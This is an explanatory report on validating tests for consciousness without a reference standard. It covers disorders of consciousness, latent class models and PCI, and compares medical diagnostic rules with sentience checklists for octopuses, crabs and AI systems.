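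Twenty years after the accident, his roommate's family had the impression he was conscious, and his doctor sent him to Liège for an evaluation. Examiners there assessed him with the CRS-R seven times in one week. He followed simple commands every time, and in two consecutive examinations he answered questions accurately, first by looking at cards marked "yes" and "no" and then with a buzzer. Scans showed damage to the brainstem, but his brain as a whole used 99.6% as much glucose as healthy brains do. Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues changed the diagnosis to incomplete locked-in syndrome, in which a patient is conscious but almost completely paralysed.

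They conclude that he had been fully conscious "all these years". The case proves that the diagnosis was wrong by the end, and a single careful examination would have corrected it. It is less clear how long it had been wrong. The nurse's report suggests that he was aware after six weeks, and damage mostly confined to the brainstem would explain why he could not show it. But one movement might have been a coincidence, and he could have regained awareness in the second year or the fifteenth.

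The patient correctly identified the name of his roommate, which he had presumably learned in the nursing home. So he had probably been aware and forming memories before anyone tested him. He didn't know his age or the date, but Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues point out that he had gone 20 years without being able to read a calendar.

Memories like this are the most direct evidence of earlier awareness that an outcome can provide, but their absence is only weak evidence against it. A patient who accurately describes a bedside conversation was probably aware of it, but one who remembers nothing may have been aware and forgotten, as often happens after a brain injury.

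### What one positive rate can mean

Without an outcome that settles who was aware, researchers may know only how many patients test positive. If p is the share of patients who have the condition, the positive rate is

p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

In the six-centre study by Bodien and colleagues, about 25% of the patients who did not visibly follow commands (60 of 241) responded on a brain test. At least three very different situations would produce this number.

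| Share truly able to follow commands | Sensitivity | Specificity | True positives | False positives | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.983 | 58 | 2 | 39 |
| 0% | any | 0.75 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

In the first case, every test result is correct. In the second, the test misses 39 patients who could follow commands, and in the third, all 60 responders are false alarms. Testing more patients would make the 25% figure more precise, but it would not help determine which of the three cases is true.

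Outside information about the errors narrows the range. Solving the formula for p gives

p = (positive rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The tests detected command-following in about 38% of patients who visibly followed commands. If the tests never gave a false positive, about 65% of the 241 patients could follow commands. If they gave false positives in 23% of patients, as the uncorrected 2011 EEG analysis did, the share would be 12%. Both estimates depend on the tests being as sensitive in patients who show no response at the bedside as in those who do, which nobody can check directly.

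For patients with brain injuries, recovery offers a partial check. In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) consider recovery into full consciousness a reasonable outcome against which to test a measure of consciousness in these patients. They add that the relevant outcome is much less clear for infants, animals or AI systems. Nearly all infants grow into people who can say what they feel, whether or not they felt anything at birth, so their later development can't show which of them were conscious then. Octopuses never become able to report what they feel.

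Researchers also can't assume that the error rates found in patients apply to other populations. Bayne and colleagues stress that a test's specificity depends on the population, so following commands may be an excellent sign of consciousness in humans but a poor one in some AI systems.

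## Testing a rule when the truth cannot be observed

A later X-ray will show a fracture that the doctor missed, but many unresponsive patients never become able to say whether they were aware. To estimate how often a rule is wrong about such patients, researchers need a substitute for the missing reference standard. The easiest is to compare the verdicts of two people who apply the rule.

### Agreement between examiners

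When two examiners disagree about a patient, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody can tell which. If they disagree about 20% of their patients, their error rates must average at least 10%. In the 2004 test of the CRS-R, the diagnoses differed for 4 of 20 patients, so at least 4 of the 40 diagnoses were wrong. There may have been more errors, because examiners who agree can both be wrong.

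Even getting clinicians to agree on a diagnosis is hard. Before the American Psychiatric Association published DSM-5, it tested the new criteria in hospitals and clinics in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians separately interviewed each patient, between four hours and two weeks apart, without knowing each other's diagnosis. Darrel Regier and colleagues published the results for 23 diagnoses in 2013. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was at least 0.6 for five of them, between 0.4 and 0.6 for nine, between 0.2 and 0.4 for six, and below 0.2 for three.

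Kappa was 0.67 for PTSD, 0.54 for borderline personality disorder and only 0.28 for major depression in adults. If two clinicians each diagnose a share q of the same patients with a disorder, the chance that one confirms the other's positive diagnosis is q + κ(1 − q). Suppose both diagnose 30% of patients with depression. With a kappa of 0.28, the second clinician would confirm only about half of the first one's diagnoses (0.3 + 0.28 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50). If both diagnosed 30% with PTSD, the figure would be 77%. PTSD has the higher kappa even though it allows far more combinations of signs than depression, so a rule that permits many combinations need not be unreliable.

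Measured agreement depends heavily on the method used. Michael Chmielewski and colleagues compared two methods in 2015, using the criteria of the previous edition. Kappa averaged 0.80 when the second clinician only listened to a recording of the first interview, but 0.47 when the second clinician interviewed the patient again. Two people who hear the same answers mostly draw the same conclusion, but patients give different answers on different days, or to different questions. The lower figure is more relevant to patients, because their diagnosis is based on a single interview.

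### Expert judgement on all the evidence

Spitzer proposed a more demanding substitute in 1983, called the LEAD standard, for "longitudinal, expert, all data". Experts follow the patient over time instead of deciding after one interview. They use all available information, including reports from relatives and ward staff, old records and the response to treatment. They discuss the case until they agree on a diagnosis, and researchers then compare the result of a quick interview or questionnaire with that diagnosis.

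This works well where errors usually come from missing information. A man may tell an interviewer that he hardly drinks, while his wife says otherwise and a blood test supports her account. Experts who know all three facts will probably be right more often than the interviewer, so their disagreement with the interviewer's verdict is good evidence against it.

It works less well where the experts have no way to recognise the condition. The man in Liège was under observation for the 20 years that doctors considered him unresponsive, but the people around him had stopped looking for awareness, so those years added no evidence. A panel that did look would still have to decide whether fixation on a bright object is a sign of awareness, and observing the same patient for longer can't settle that.

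If the panel sees all the data, it also sees the result of the test being evaluated, which will influence its verdict and make the test seem more accurate than it is. Researchers can withhold that result, but then the panel no longer has all the data. The panel's consensus is also still a judgment, so someone should check whether a second panel would reach the same one.

### Composite reference standards

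Researchers can replace the panel with a fixed rule that combines several imperfect tests. The European guideline's any-of rule for combining bedside and brain tests is an example. If researchers use it as the reference standard for evaluating a new test, they will count every false positive from the component tests as a true case.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose 20% of patients are aware, and each component detects 60% of them and is wrongly positive in 5% of unaware patients, independently of the other components. The table shows how accurate a new test would appear if it were never wrong.

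| Components in the any-of composite | Patients the composite calls aware (truth: 20%) | Apparent sensitivity of a perfect test | Apparent specificity of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 75% | 90% |
| 2 | 25% | 68% | 96% |
| 5 | 38% | 52% | 99.7% |

With five components, the composite identifies nearly every aware patient, but it also labels almost as many unaware patients aware. The perfect test correctly classifies those patients as unaware, but each one is counted as a miss when the test is judged against the composite. An all-of composite, which requires every component to be positive, has the opposite bias. With two components, the perfect test would appear to have a specificity of only 86%, because it would identify aware patients whom the composite had missed.

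Schiller and colleagues analyzed this bias for any-of composites in 2016, using chlamydia tests as their example. They concluded that such a composite is guaranteed to improve on a single imperfect test only if none of its components ever gives a false positive and the new test's errors are unrelated to the composite's. Related errors can make a bad test look good. For example, if the composite includes EEG, and muscle activity causes false positives in both that EEG and a new EEG analysis, the new analysis's shared false positives will be counted as correct.

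The extreme case is a test that is part of the composite it is judged against. Whenever fMRI is positive, a composite that includes fMRI is positive too, so fMRI can't have a false positive against it. Its specificity would be 100% even if the scanner produced random results.

### Latent class models

A composite discards information, since a patient with one positive test out of five counts the same as a patient with five. Latent class models use the whole pattern of results. They assume that patients fall into two unobserved (latent) classes, those with the condition and those without it, and estimate the size of each class and the error rates of the tests at the same time.

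With three yes-or-no tests, a patient can have any of eight patterns of results. The frequencies of the eight patterns must add up to 100%, so only seven are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the share of patients who have the condition, three sensitivities and three specificities. Two tests are too few, because they give three independent frequencies for five unknowns.

Seven equations can determine seven unknowns only if the tests err independently, which means that within each class one test's result says nothing about another's. Tests that detect the same condition will then be positive together more often than chance would produce, and the condition is the only reason. Let p be the share with the condition, and let J be a test's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which is zero for a test that is no better than guessing. The excess of joint positives for tests 1 and 2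 is

c₁₂ = p(1 − p) × J₁ × J₂

Tests 1 and 3 and tests 2 and 3 have the same kind of excess, and combining the three isolates the quality of a single test:

c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃ = p(1 − p) × J₁²

The share of patients who are positive on all three tests then separates p from J, and each test's own positive rate separates its sensitivity from its specificity. Suppose 40% of patients are aware, and each test has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. Each test is positive in 27% of patients. Two given tests would both be positive in 7.3% if they were unrelated, but they are both positive in 14.6%. From these figures and the share with three positives (8.6%), the model recovers the 40%, the 60% and the 95% exactly, though nobody ever learned which patients were aware. (A mirror image, with the two classes exchanged, fits equally well, so one also has to assume that the tests are better than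 guessing.)

In 2010, Direk Limmathurotsakul and colleagues used a latent class model to evaluate tests for melioidosis, a dangerous bacterial infection, in patients in Thailand. Doctors had treated growing the bacterium from a sample as the gold standard, but the researchers estimated its sensitivity at only about 60%. Earlier studies had therefore probably counted many correct positive results from other tests as false positives.

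If the tests don't err independently, the estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose tests 1 and 2 are two analyses of the same EEG recording and always give the same result, right or wrong. Because they always agree, the model estimates that each has 100% sensitivity and 100% specificity. It also estimates that 27% of patients are aware, which is the two tests' positive rate, when the true share is 40%. With three tests, the model's fit wouldn't reveal the error, because seven unknowns can reproduce seven frequencies exactly. A fourth test gives 15 free frequencies for nine unknowns, and the extra six can reveal a poor fit.

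However, no number of tests can show what the two classes represent. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 patients are aware but 100 of those 400 are deaf, and that every test uses spoken commands. Each test is positive in 60% of the aware patients who can hear and in 5% of everyone else. The model will estimate that one class contains 30% of the patients, and that each test has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. It will fit perfectly however many such tests the researcher adds. But that class contains only the patients who are both aware and able to hear. The true share of aware patients is 40%, and each test's true sensitivity to awareness is about 46%.

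Limmathurotsakul and colleagues could call their class "infected" because growing the bacterium practically proves infection. No test comes that close to proving covert awareness, and a well-preserved cortex, intact hearing or a calm recording could each make several brain tests positive together, even without awareness. Researchers would also struggle to get a stable estimate, because the formula divides by how much more often tests agree than expected by chance, and for fMRI and EEG responses that difference is close to zero.

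### Setting a cut-off on people who can report

Another approach is to find a measure that separates conscious from unconscious states in people whose consciousness is hardly in dispute, then apply it unchanged to patients who can't report. *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali, Gosseries and colleagues, 2013) introduced the best-developed example, the perturbational complexity index (PCI). The patient doesn't have to hear, understand or do anything. According to *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, an expert review from 2026, the index followed from the observation that direct brain stimulation produced widespread, complex responses in minimally conscious patients but only simple, local ones in vegetative patients.

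*Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* sets out the calculation in three steps:

1. A magnetic coil held against the head sends a pulse into the cortex, and a dense cap of EEG electrodes (62 in this case) records the brain's response for 300 milliseconds. 
2. A computer estimates where in the cortex the response occurred, and builds a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment. An entry is 1 if the pulse caused significant activity there at that time, and 0 if it did not.
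3. A compression algorithm, similar to those that shrink computer files, measures how much the table can be shortened.

The algorithm reads the entries in order and starts a new piece whenever it reaches a sequence that it hasn't met before. Sixteen zeros in a row make only two pieces, and 0101010101010101 makes three. The irregular sequence 0001101001000101 makes six. If c is the number of pieces, L the number of entries in the table, and H a correction for the share of ones (it equals 1 when half the entries are ones), then

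PCI = c × log₂ L / (L × H)

The table compresses well if the response stays near the coil, because nearly all the entries are zero, or if the response spreads everywhere in the same form, because the rows repeat. PCI is high only if the pulse affects many parts of the cortex and they respond differently from one another. Integrated information theory inspired this combination, but Negro and Mudrik, in *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases*, argue that the index's validity now rests more on its practical success, above all in predicting recovery, than on the theory, so people who reject the theory can still use the index.

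In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) set the cut-off for their index using a benchmark group of 150 people, who were either healthy or brain-injured but able to communicate. Some were awake, and others were unresponsive but reported on waking that they had experienced something, as people do after dreams or ketamine anaesthesia. A third set, in deep sleep or under other anaesthetics, reported no experience. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious conditions from the unconscious ones without error.

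Casarotto and colleagues then applied the same cut-off to patients who couldn't communicate, and 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients and 9 of 43 vegetative patients were above it. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020) reports a repeat of the test in Moscow, where 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 unresponsive patients had high values.

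The perfect result in the benchmark group was partly to be expected, because Casarotto and colleagues chose the cut-off to fit those same people. The minimally conscious patients are a fairer test of sensitivity, since the cut-off was already fixed, and 47 of the 50 in the two studies scored above it. The command tests detected only 38% of the patients who visibly followed commands, so a low value on the index is stronger evidence against awareness than a failed command test. If 20% of vegetative patients are aware, and the index has a sensitivity of 94.7% and a specificity of 98%, a low value reduces the chance of awareness to about 1%. But nobody can measure the index's sensitivity in aware patients who show no behaviour at all. If it is only 60% in that group, a low value reduces the chance only to about 9%.

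The high values in 13 of the 54 vegetative patients are harder to interpret. With a false-positive rate of 2%, only about one of the 54 would have reached the cut-off by mistake, so the kind of error that the benchmark group could reveal doesn't explain all 13. However, the unconscious people in that group had healthy brains and were asleep or drugged, while the brain-injured people were awake and conscious. The group showed that someone with an injured brain can reach the cut-off, but it included no one who was both brain-injured and unconscious, so it couldn't show how often such patients reach it.

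In *Thermodynamics of consciousness*, a 2026 study of 17 patients, every minimally conscious patient had a higher PCI than every vegetative patient. This perfect match with behaviour is the best possible result only if none of the vegetative patients was aware. If some were, an accurate index should not have matched the bedside diagnosis perfectly.

Calibration also depends on trusting the reports. *The measurement of consciousness* calls a system a "platinum standard" if researchers assume, without testing, that it is associated with consciousness, and makes this assumption for the normally functioning adult human brain. Its definition excludes brains that contain unusual chemicals, such as those of volunteers under propofol or ketamine. For these volunteers, researchers must also assume that people remember correctly after waking. A volunteer who reports nothing may have had an experience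 and forgotten it. If this happens often, the cut-off of 0.31 separates the states that people remember from the states they don't, and a patient with a low value could still feel pain.

In *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, Brown, Paul and Birch ask whether PCI tracks experience at all, or only functional states such as coma, sleep and wakefulness, which could occur with or without experience. Dreams partly answer this question. A dreaming person is asleep and unresponsive, like a person in deep sleep, but has a high PCI and reports an experience afterwards. So PCI doesn't simply measure whether someone is awake or able to respond. It could still measure some feature of brain activity that usually accompanies experience in healthy people but can persist without it after an injury.

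### What exactly is being validated?

Clinical validation ordinarily compares a new test with a gold standard. In *Consilience, clinical validation, and global disorders of consciousness* (2016), the philosopher Andrew Peterson argues that applying this method to brain imaging has led researchers into systematic errors, because they are confused about what exactly they are validating and what counts as the gold standard.

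In 2014, Johan Stender and colleagues compared two kinds of brain scan with the CRS-R. A scan of the brain's use of glucose identified 93% of the minimally conscious patients, and fMRI with mental imagery identified 45%, taking the bedside examination as correct. But they also reported that 13 patients who were vegetative on the CRS-R had brain activity compatible with consciousness on at least one scan, and suggested that the examination had missed something. If the CRS-R is the standard, those 13 patients are false positives. If it isn't, the 93% and 45% don't measure how often the scans detect awareness when it is present. Owen (2014), in *Diagnostic accuracy of brain imaging in the vegetative state*, commented that the results highlight the many theoretical and methodological challenges of studying these patients.

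The fMRI figure is also misleading if it counts every failed mental imagery test as a missed case of consciousness. The test measures whether a patient can follow a command, so a patient who follows a mirror with the eyes but understands no language will correctly fail. It is similarly unclear what a high PCI value shows. Casarotto and colleagues write that vegetative patients with high values may retain a "capacity for consciousness", which is a weaker claim than that they are conscious now.

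Peterson's alternative is consilience, reasoning in which a hypothesis becomes more plausible the better it fits several pieces of evidence from independent sources. No single source has to serve as the gold standard. *Brain imaging reveals covert consciousness during behavioral unresponsiveness induced by propofol* takes the same view. It concedes that neither patients nor anaesthetised volunteers can provide a true validation of the imagery test, and defends the test by how well its findings fit with other evidence.

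For an individual patient, consilience can be convincing. Suppose an unresponsive woman has a high PCI, her brain activity changes when she is asked to imagine playing tennis, and a year later she can repeat what a nurse said on the day of the scan. An artefact in the EEG might explain the first result and a statistical mistake the second, but neither would explain the memory. Nine of Stender's 13 patients later recovered consciousness, but this is weaker evidence that they were conscious when scanned, because a less damaged brain would explain both the scan and the recovery. Further evidence adds less if it could be wrong for the same reason as the rest, as with overlapping signs in a count.

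Consilience can make it plausible that this woman was aware. Unlike a gold standard, though, it doesn't give the tests' sensitivity or specificity, so a doctor still won't know how many aware patients they miss.

### Three strategies and the circularity in each

Bayne and colleagues face the same difficulty with tests of consciousness in general. To find a test's error rates, researchers would have to know who is conscious, and if they knew that, they wouldn't need the test. Bayne and colleagues discuss three strategies, which researchers can combine.

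The simplest strategy is to extend a test that people already accept. For example, doctors trust a brain scan showing that a patient is imagining tennis on request because they already trust a hand squeezed on request as a sign of consciousness. The objection is that this assumes, without giving a reason, that following commands indicates consciousness. Bayne and colleagues admit this but doubt that anyone needs such a reason. Someone who wanted one could look for independent evidence that links the two, or could define consciousness so that anything that reliably follows commands has it. That definition would remove the circularity, but it would not tell families what they want to know, which is whether the patient feels anything. A more serious limit is that the strategy justifies a new test only in the population where people already accept the original.

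A theory of consciousness could let us extend a test to cases where we can't check the result. If consciousness depends on a certain process in the brain, a test for that process is a test for consciousness. Fingelkurts, Fingelkurts and colleagues (2014), in *Do we need a theory-based assessment of consciousness*, argue that doctors need such a theory because researchers don't agree on reliable markers for patients who can't report. But researchers don't agree on a theory either. Bayne and colleagues cite a count of at least 22 that people take seriously, and most describe healthy adult humans, so it is often unclear what they imply for anyone else. *Consciousness at sea*, from 2025, adds that markers chosen without a theory are no better, because nothing explains why they should be reliable.

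Researchers test a theory of consciousness by checking its predictions about who is conscious, which requires tests of consciousness. If they then use the theory to justify those same tests, the reasoning is circular and neither has independent support. The EEG rule that Fingelkurts and colleagues recommend has a similar weakness. Under this rule, a measure of awareness is acceptable only if healthy people score at least as high as minimally conscious patients, and those patients score higher than vegetative ones. Because the patients are grouped by bedside diagnosis, any measure that meets the rule will tend to confirm those diagnoses.

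One reply is to test theories only on consensus cases, the individuals who nearly everyone agrees are conscious or are not. This avoids the circularity, but Bayne and colleagues doubt that it is enough, because researchers would still have to justify applying the theory to all other individuals. The other reply is that the circularity is real but not vicious, because researchers can use theory to correct the tests, and tests to correct the theory, as both develop.

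Bayne and colleagues favour a third strategy, the iterative natural kind strategy, which builds on this reply. It treats consciousness as a natural kind, like gold. Researchers start from ordinary judgements, for example that people who report an experience are having one, and collect many tests that fit those judgements. They try the tests on consensus cases and see which agree. They then apply the tests to a neighbouring population, such as patients with brain injuries, and see which still agree. The results change how much they trust each test, including in the population where they began.

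Thermometry developed in a similar way. People first judged heat by touch, and built instruments that agreed with touch in clear cases, such as boiling water and ice. Later they trusted the instruments more than their hands. But nobody could check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, because that would have required a thermometer already known to be right. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how the physicist Victor Regnault dealt with this problem in the 1840s. He reasoned that thermometers of a good type should at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled with air at different densities agreed closely, so he preferred air thermometers.

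The objection to this strategy is that it starts from intuitions about who is conscious, which the tests were supposed to improve on. Negro and Mudrik reply that researchers need intuition only for the obvious cases, such as that healthy adults are conscious and shoes are not. Researchers use those cases to find markers, then use the markers rather than intuition to decide the disputed cases. Bayne and colleagues add that the starting judgements can still be corrected, as judgements of heat by touch could be.

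This answers the charge of circularity well, but it doesn't guarantee that the process will arrive at a measure of consciousness. Regnault's test could expose a bad thermometer but not show that the good ones measured heat rather than something that varies with it. Physicists became confident of that later, when temperature turned out to obey simple laws that also predicted other things. Agreement among tests of consciousness has the same weakness as a latent class, because tests that all require a well-preserved cortex would agree whether or not the cortex supported any experience. Researchers learn more from cases where the candidates occur separately, such as dreams, in which people have experiences without being awake.

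The tests will often conflict as well. Bayne and colleagues describe a patient who passes an imagery test but shows no sign of following the story of a film. Either the first result is a false positive or the second is a false negative, and they suggest weighing the two by what is known about each test's errors. Suppose the imagery test has a sensitivity of 38% and a specificity of 95%, the film test has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 90%, and their errors are independent. The pass multiplies the odds of consciousness by 7.6 and the failure multiplies them by 0.56, for a combined factor of about 4.2. This raises a prior probability of 20% to 51%. The same patient would count as conscious under an any-of rule and unconscious under an all-of rule. Negro and Mudrik point out that such a probability describes the doctor's uncertainty, not how conscious the patient is.

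The error rates in that calculation have to come from a population where someone could estimate them. Negro and Mudrik therefore think that even a well-validated test needs a separate argument before anyone applies it to a new population. They recommend arguing only from similarities that help explain consciousness or that consciousness helps explain. Scientists discovered sound waves this way, by noticing that sound behaves like waves in water. A vegetative patient shares a human brain with the volunteers in the PCI benchmark group, so the argument requires only a small extrapolation, although the injury may have changed the mechanisms on which the argument depends.

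## Sentience checklists for animals and AI compared with the medical rules

Researchers have written checklists for judging whether animals and machines feel anything, even though an octopus's brain is very unlike a human's and a language model has no brain. These checklists combine signs in ways doctors would recognise.

### Eight criteria for octopuses, crabs and their relatives

In 2021 the British government was considering whether animal welfare law should cover cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses) and decapods (crabs, lobsters, crayfish and shrimps). Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, used more than 300 studies to assess which of these animals meet eight criteria:

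1. The animal has nociceptors, which are nerve cells that respond to harmful stimuli.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerves connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or the animal's own brain chemicals change how it responds to harm.
5. It weighs harm against reward.
6. It protects an injured part of its body flexibly, for instance by tending the wound.
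7. It learns to associate harm with neutral stimuli, or learns new ways to avoid harm.
8. When injured, it seeks out painkillers or anaesthetics.

An influential list from 1991 counted any response that limits damage to the body as a sign. But a severed octopus arm, with no brain attached, still pulls away from a pinch or acid, though not from a gentle touch. Birch and colleagues therefore chose behaviours that probably need a central nervous system.

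They rated their confidence that each group of animals meets each criterion, and counted a criterion only if their confidence was high or very high. Meeting seven or eight criteria is very strong evidence of sentience, five or six is strong evidence, three or four is substantial evidence, and two is some evidence. If an animal meets one or none, its sentience is unknown if the evidence on the other criteria is uncertain, and unlikely if good research has shown that it doesn't meet them. The last column of the table shows the count when criteria rated with medium confidence are included.

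| Animals | Criteria met | Evidence of sentience | Criteria met if medium confidence counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | very strong | 8 |
| True crabs | 5 | strong | 5 |
| Cuttlefish | 4 | substantial | 6 |
| Squid | 4 | substantial | 5 |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 3 | substantial | 4 |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 3 | substantial | 4 |
| Spiny lobsters | 2 | some | 3 |
| Caridean shrimps | 2 | some | 4 |
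| Penaeid shrimps | 1 | unknown | 2 |
| Nautiluses | 1 | unknown | 2 |

Two later versions of the review, *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* and a paper on cephalopods by Schnell and colleagues, give the same counts for the groups they report.

The scheme is a k-of-n rule with several thresholds and no required sign. Each criterion must pass its own threshold before it counts, as with the signs of depression. Six of the ten groups would move up a grade if that threshold were medium confidence. The grade describes how strong the evidence is, not how much the animal feels.

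Some of the criteria overlap. An animal can't have nerves connecting its nociceptors to integrative brain regions without having both, so meeting the third criterion guarantees the first two, and an animal can reach "substantial" evidence on anatomy alone. In a foreword to the review, the psychologist Nicola Clayton asks whether the fourth and eighth criteria tend to occur together, since both concern painkillers. Birch and colleagues regard the eighth criterion as compelling by itself and the first as only a small part of any case. They decided against numerical weights, which they thought would be somewhat arbitrary, but counting the criteria gives these two equal weight. They call the scheme a rule of thumb and ask users to consider the evidence as a whole.

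As a check on easier cases, Birch and colleagues point out that laboratory rats would meet all eight criteria, while jellyfish and sea anemones would not convincingly meet any. The rats show that the criteria are not impossibly strict. The jellyfish and sea anemones are weaker evidence that the criteria are not too lenient, because the team deliberately avoided criteria that an animal without a central nervous system could satisfy.

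Birch and colleagues were never confident that a group fails a criterion. Every gap reflects missing research, so the count partly measures how much scientists have studied an animal. They still recommended legal protection for all cephalopods and decapods, including nautiluses and penaeid shrimps, which meet one criterion each. They argue that the law already protects all vertebrates based on evidence from a few well-studied species such as the rat. Generalizing in this way is more reasonable for related species, which have similar nervous systems, than for patients, since a doctor can't conclude that one patient is aware because another was.

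### Two checklists without a cut-off

In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 co-authors published a checklist for AI systems, which Simon and Long summarise in *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious*. Butlin, Long and colleagues assumed that the brain produces consciousness by computation, which a machine could in principle carry out too. They took several scientific theories of consciousness and derived from each a short list of properties that a conscious system would need.

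Global workspace theory, for example, requires specialised modules and a workspace that broadcasts information to all of them. The best candidate for a workspace in a language model is the residual stream, a running record that each layer reads and adds to. If each module sits in one layer, later modules cannot send information back to earlier ones, so the stream does not broadcast to all of them. If the modules are spread over many layers, they are not separate from the workspace. Either way, the language models of 2023 lacked a property that the theory requires.

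Butlin, Long and colleagues hold that the more of their listed properties a system has, the more confident one should be that it is conscious, but they set no number at which a system counts as conscious. None of the systems they examined had every property, but they found no property that was out of reach for AI systems in the near future. The revised version, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), also uses the indicators to raise or lower confidence that a system is conscious.

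Adding up properties from different theories can mislead. Suppose four theories each require four properties for consciousness. A system with all four properties from one theory may be conscious if that theory is right, while a system with one property from each theory has the same total but is not conscious according to any of them. Each theory's list works like an all-of rule, so reporting the results for each theory would be more informative than reporting one total.

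Pennartz and colleagues also set no cut-off. Their six indicators are goal-directed behaviour, a brain suited to combining the senses, accurate perception together with judgement of one's own performance, memory for particular events, susceptibility to illusions, and treating objects as fixed in place while moving around them. They take agreement among the indicators, not any single one, as the evidence for consciousness. They think rodents and birds do well on all six, although the research is incomplete.

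Pennartz and colleagues compare their approach to the Glasgow Coma Scale, which adds up scores for eye opening, movement and speech, and to the minimum number of symptoms in DSM-5. The coma scale is the closer match because it gives a grade, whereas the DSM relies on the kind of cut-off they reject. They concede that they have no point system yet, and that their indicators are broad patterns of behaviour, while the coma scale scores simple responses.

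Farisco and colleagues applied the same list to patients with brain injuries and found that one indicator hardly worked, because a patient who cannot move around a room cannot show that objects seem fixed in place. They suggest instead recording the brain activity that accompanies planning a route.

### A checklist that produces probabilities

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) uses 206 indicators, ranging from being made of carbon-based molecules to solving visual puzzles. Experts estimate how likely a system is to have each one. The indicators provide evidence about 20 broader features, such as attention and intelligence. How much each feature matters depends on which of 13 "stances" on consciousness one adopts. Some stances are scientific theories, and others are looser, such as the view that anything that seems like a person in conversation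 is probably conscious.

The researchers estimate how often a system without consciousness would have each feature (the false-positive rate) and how many times more often a conscious system would. At one setting, having a feature multiplies the odds of consciousness by about 6.7, and lacking it multiplies them by about 0.3. Every system starts with a one-in-six probability of being conscious. The final figure is an average over the 13 stances, weighted by how plausible a small group of experts found each one.

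| System | Probability of consciousness | Likelihood ratio of all the evidence | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 85% | 28 | the researchers |
| Chickens | 49% | 4.6 | two experts |
| Language models of 2024 | 8% | 0.43 | 16 experts, ten of whom answered only some questions |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 0.6% | 0.05 | the researchers |

(A probability of 0.6% would imply a likelihood ratio of about 0.03 for ELIZA, so the reported 0.05 probably comes from rounding.) Shiller and colleagues warn against concluding that language models had an 8% chance of being conscious, because that figure depends heavily on the starting probability. They are more confident in the ranking and in whether the evidence raises or lowers each probability. Results for language models also vary widely between stances, from 2% to 57%.

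To check the model, Shiller and colleagues look at whether its results for the other three systems make sense. It does not rank ELIZA above humans, which would clearly be wrong. The 85% for humans looks low, but the model leaves out what people know from their own experience. With a starting probability of one half, the figure rises to 95%.

But ELIZA is a much easier case than a modern language model. It picked out keywords and replied from a fixed script, so its low score shows only that a crude imitation of conversation does not score highly on the model. To test whether a good imitation would, researchers need a system that talks as well as a modern language model but that everyone agrees is not conscious.

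The calculation resembles the weighted sum for lupus, since multiplying likelihood ratios is equivalent to adding their logarithms. Grouping indicators under features, like grouping signs into domains for lupus, helps limit double counting. Shiller and colleagues acknowledge that many of their indicators are correlated and that the grouping only partly solves this problem.

The next table matches each checklist with a medical rule. Pennartz and colleagues chose the medical counterparts for their own checklist. The other three comparisons are this report's own, based on how the rules work.

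| Checklist | How it reaches a verdict | Medical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Birch and colleagues | the number of criteria met sets a grade | k-of-n rules, such as those of the DSM |
| Butlin, Long and colleagues | more indicators justify more confidence, with no cut-off | the CRS-R total when doctors use it to follow a patient, not to diagnose |
| Pennartz and colleagues | agreement among six indicators gives a grade | the Glasgow Coma Scale and DSM-5 |
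| Shiller and colleagues | evidence of different strengths changes a probability | weighted sums, such as the lupus criteria |

None of the four checklists uses the rule that doctors use for awareness, under which one sign is enough. Birch and colleagues say that no single criterion is conclusive.

### The argument from precedent

Negro and Mudrik list tests for patients, animals and AI systems in one table, and think that researchers could adapt some of them from one population to another. The general case for borrowing from medicine has three premises:

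1. Doctors reach usable verdicts about awareness from signs alone.
2. Animals and AI systems pose the same kind of problem, because nobody can observe their experience directly either.
3. A rule that works for one population will also work for another that poses the same kind of problem.

If all three are true, anyone who trusts the CRS-R should also trust a similar checklist for an octopus or a language model.

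The first premise leaves out much of what doctors know. An unresponsive patient is human and was usually talking before the injury. The patient was once a consensus case, so the examiner only has to find out whether an ability that certainly existed has survived. It is unclear whether an octopus or an AI system ever had that ability.

This background knowledge affects the verdict through the prior probability. If 20% of similar patients are aware, a sign with a likelihood ratio of 38, like the strict brain test in the earlier example, raises the probability of awareness to 90%. The same sign raises a prior of 1% to only 28%, and a prior of 0.1% to about 4%. People disagree about the prior for AI systems by at least that much, and Shiller and colleagues do not claim that their prior of one in six is correct.

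Shared biology can partly replace a patient's history. Birch and colleagues explain that other mammals have a neocortex with the same six layers as the human one, and that birds have a structure with similar connections. But humans and invertebrates have evolved separately for more than 500 million years, and invertebrate brains lack even the basic plan of a vertebrate brain. Birch and colleagues point out that an octopus's eye also differs from a mammal's, yet octopuses can see. This is a good reason not to rule out sentience in octopuses, but it doesn't make sentience as likely at the outset as it is in a patient who was conscious last month.

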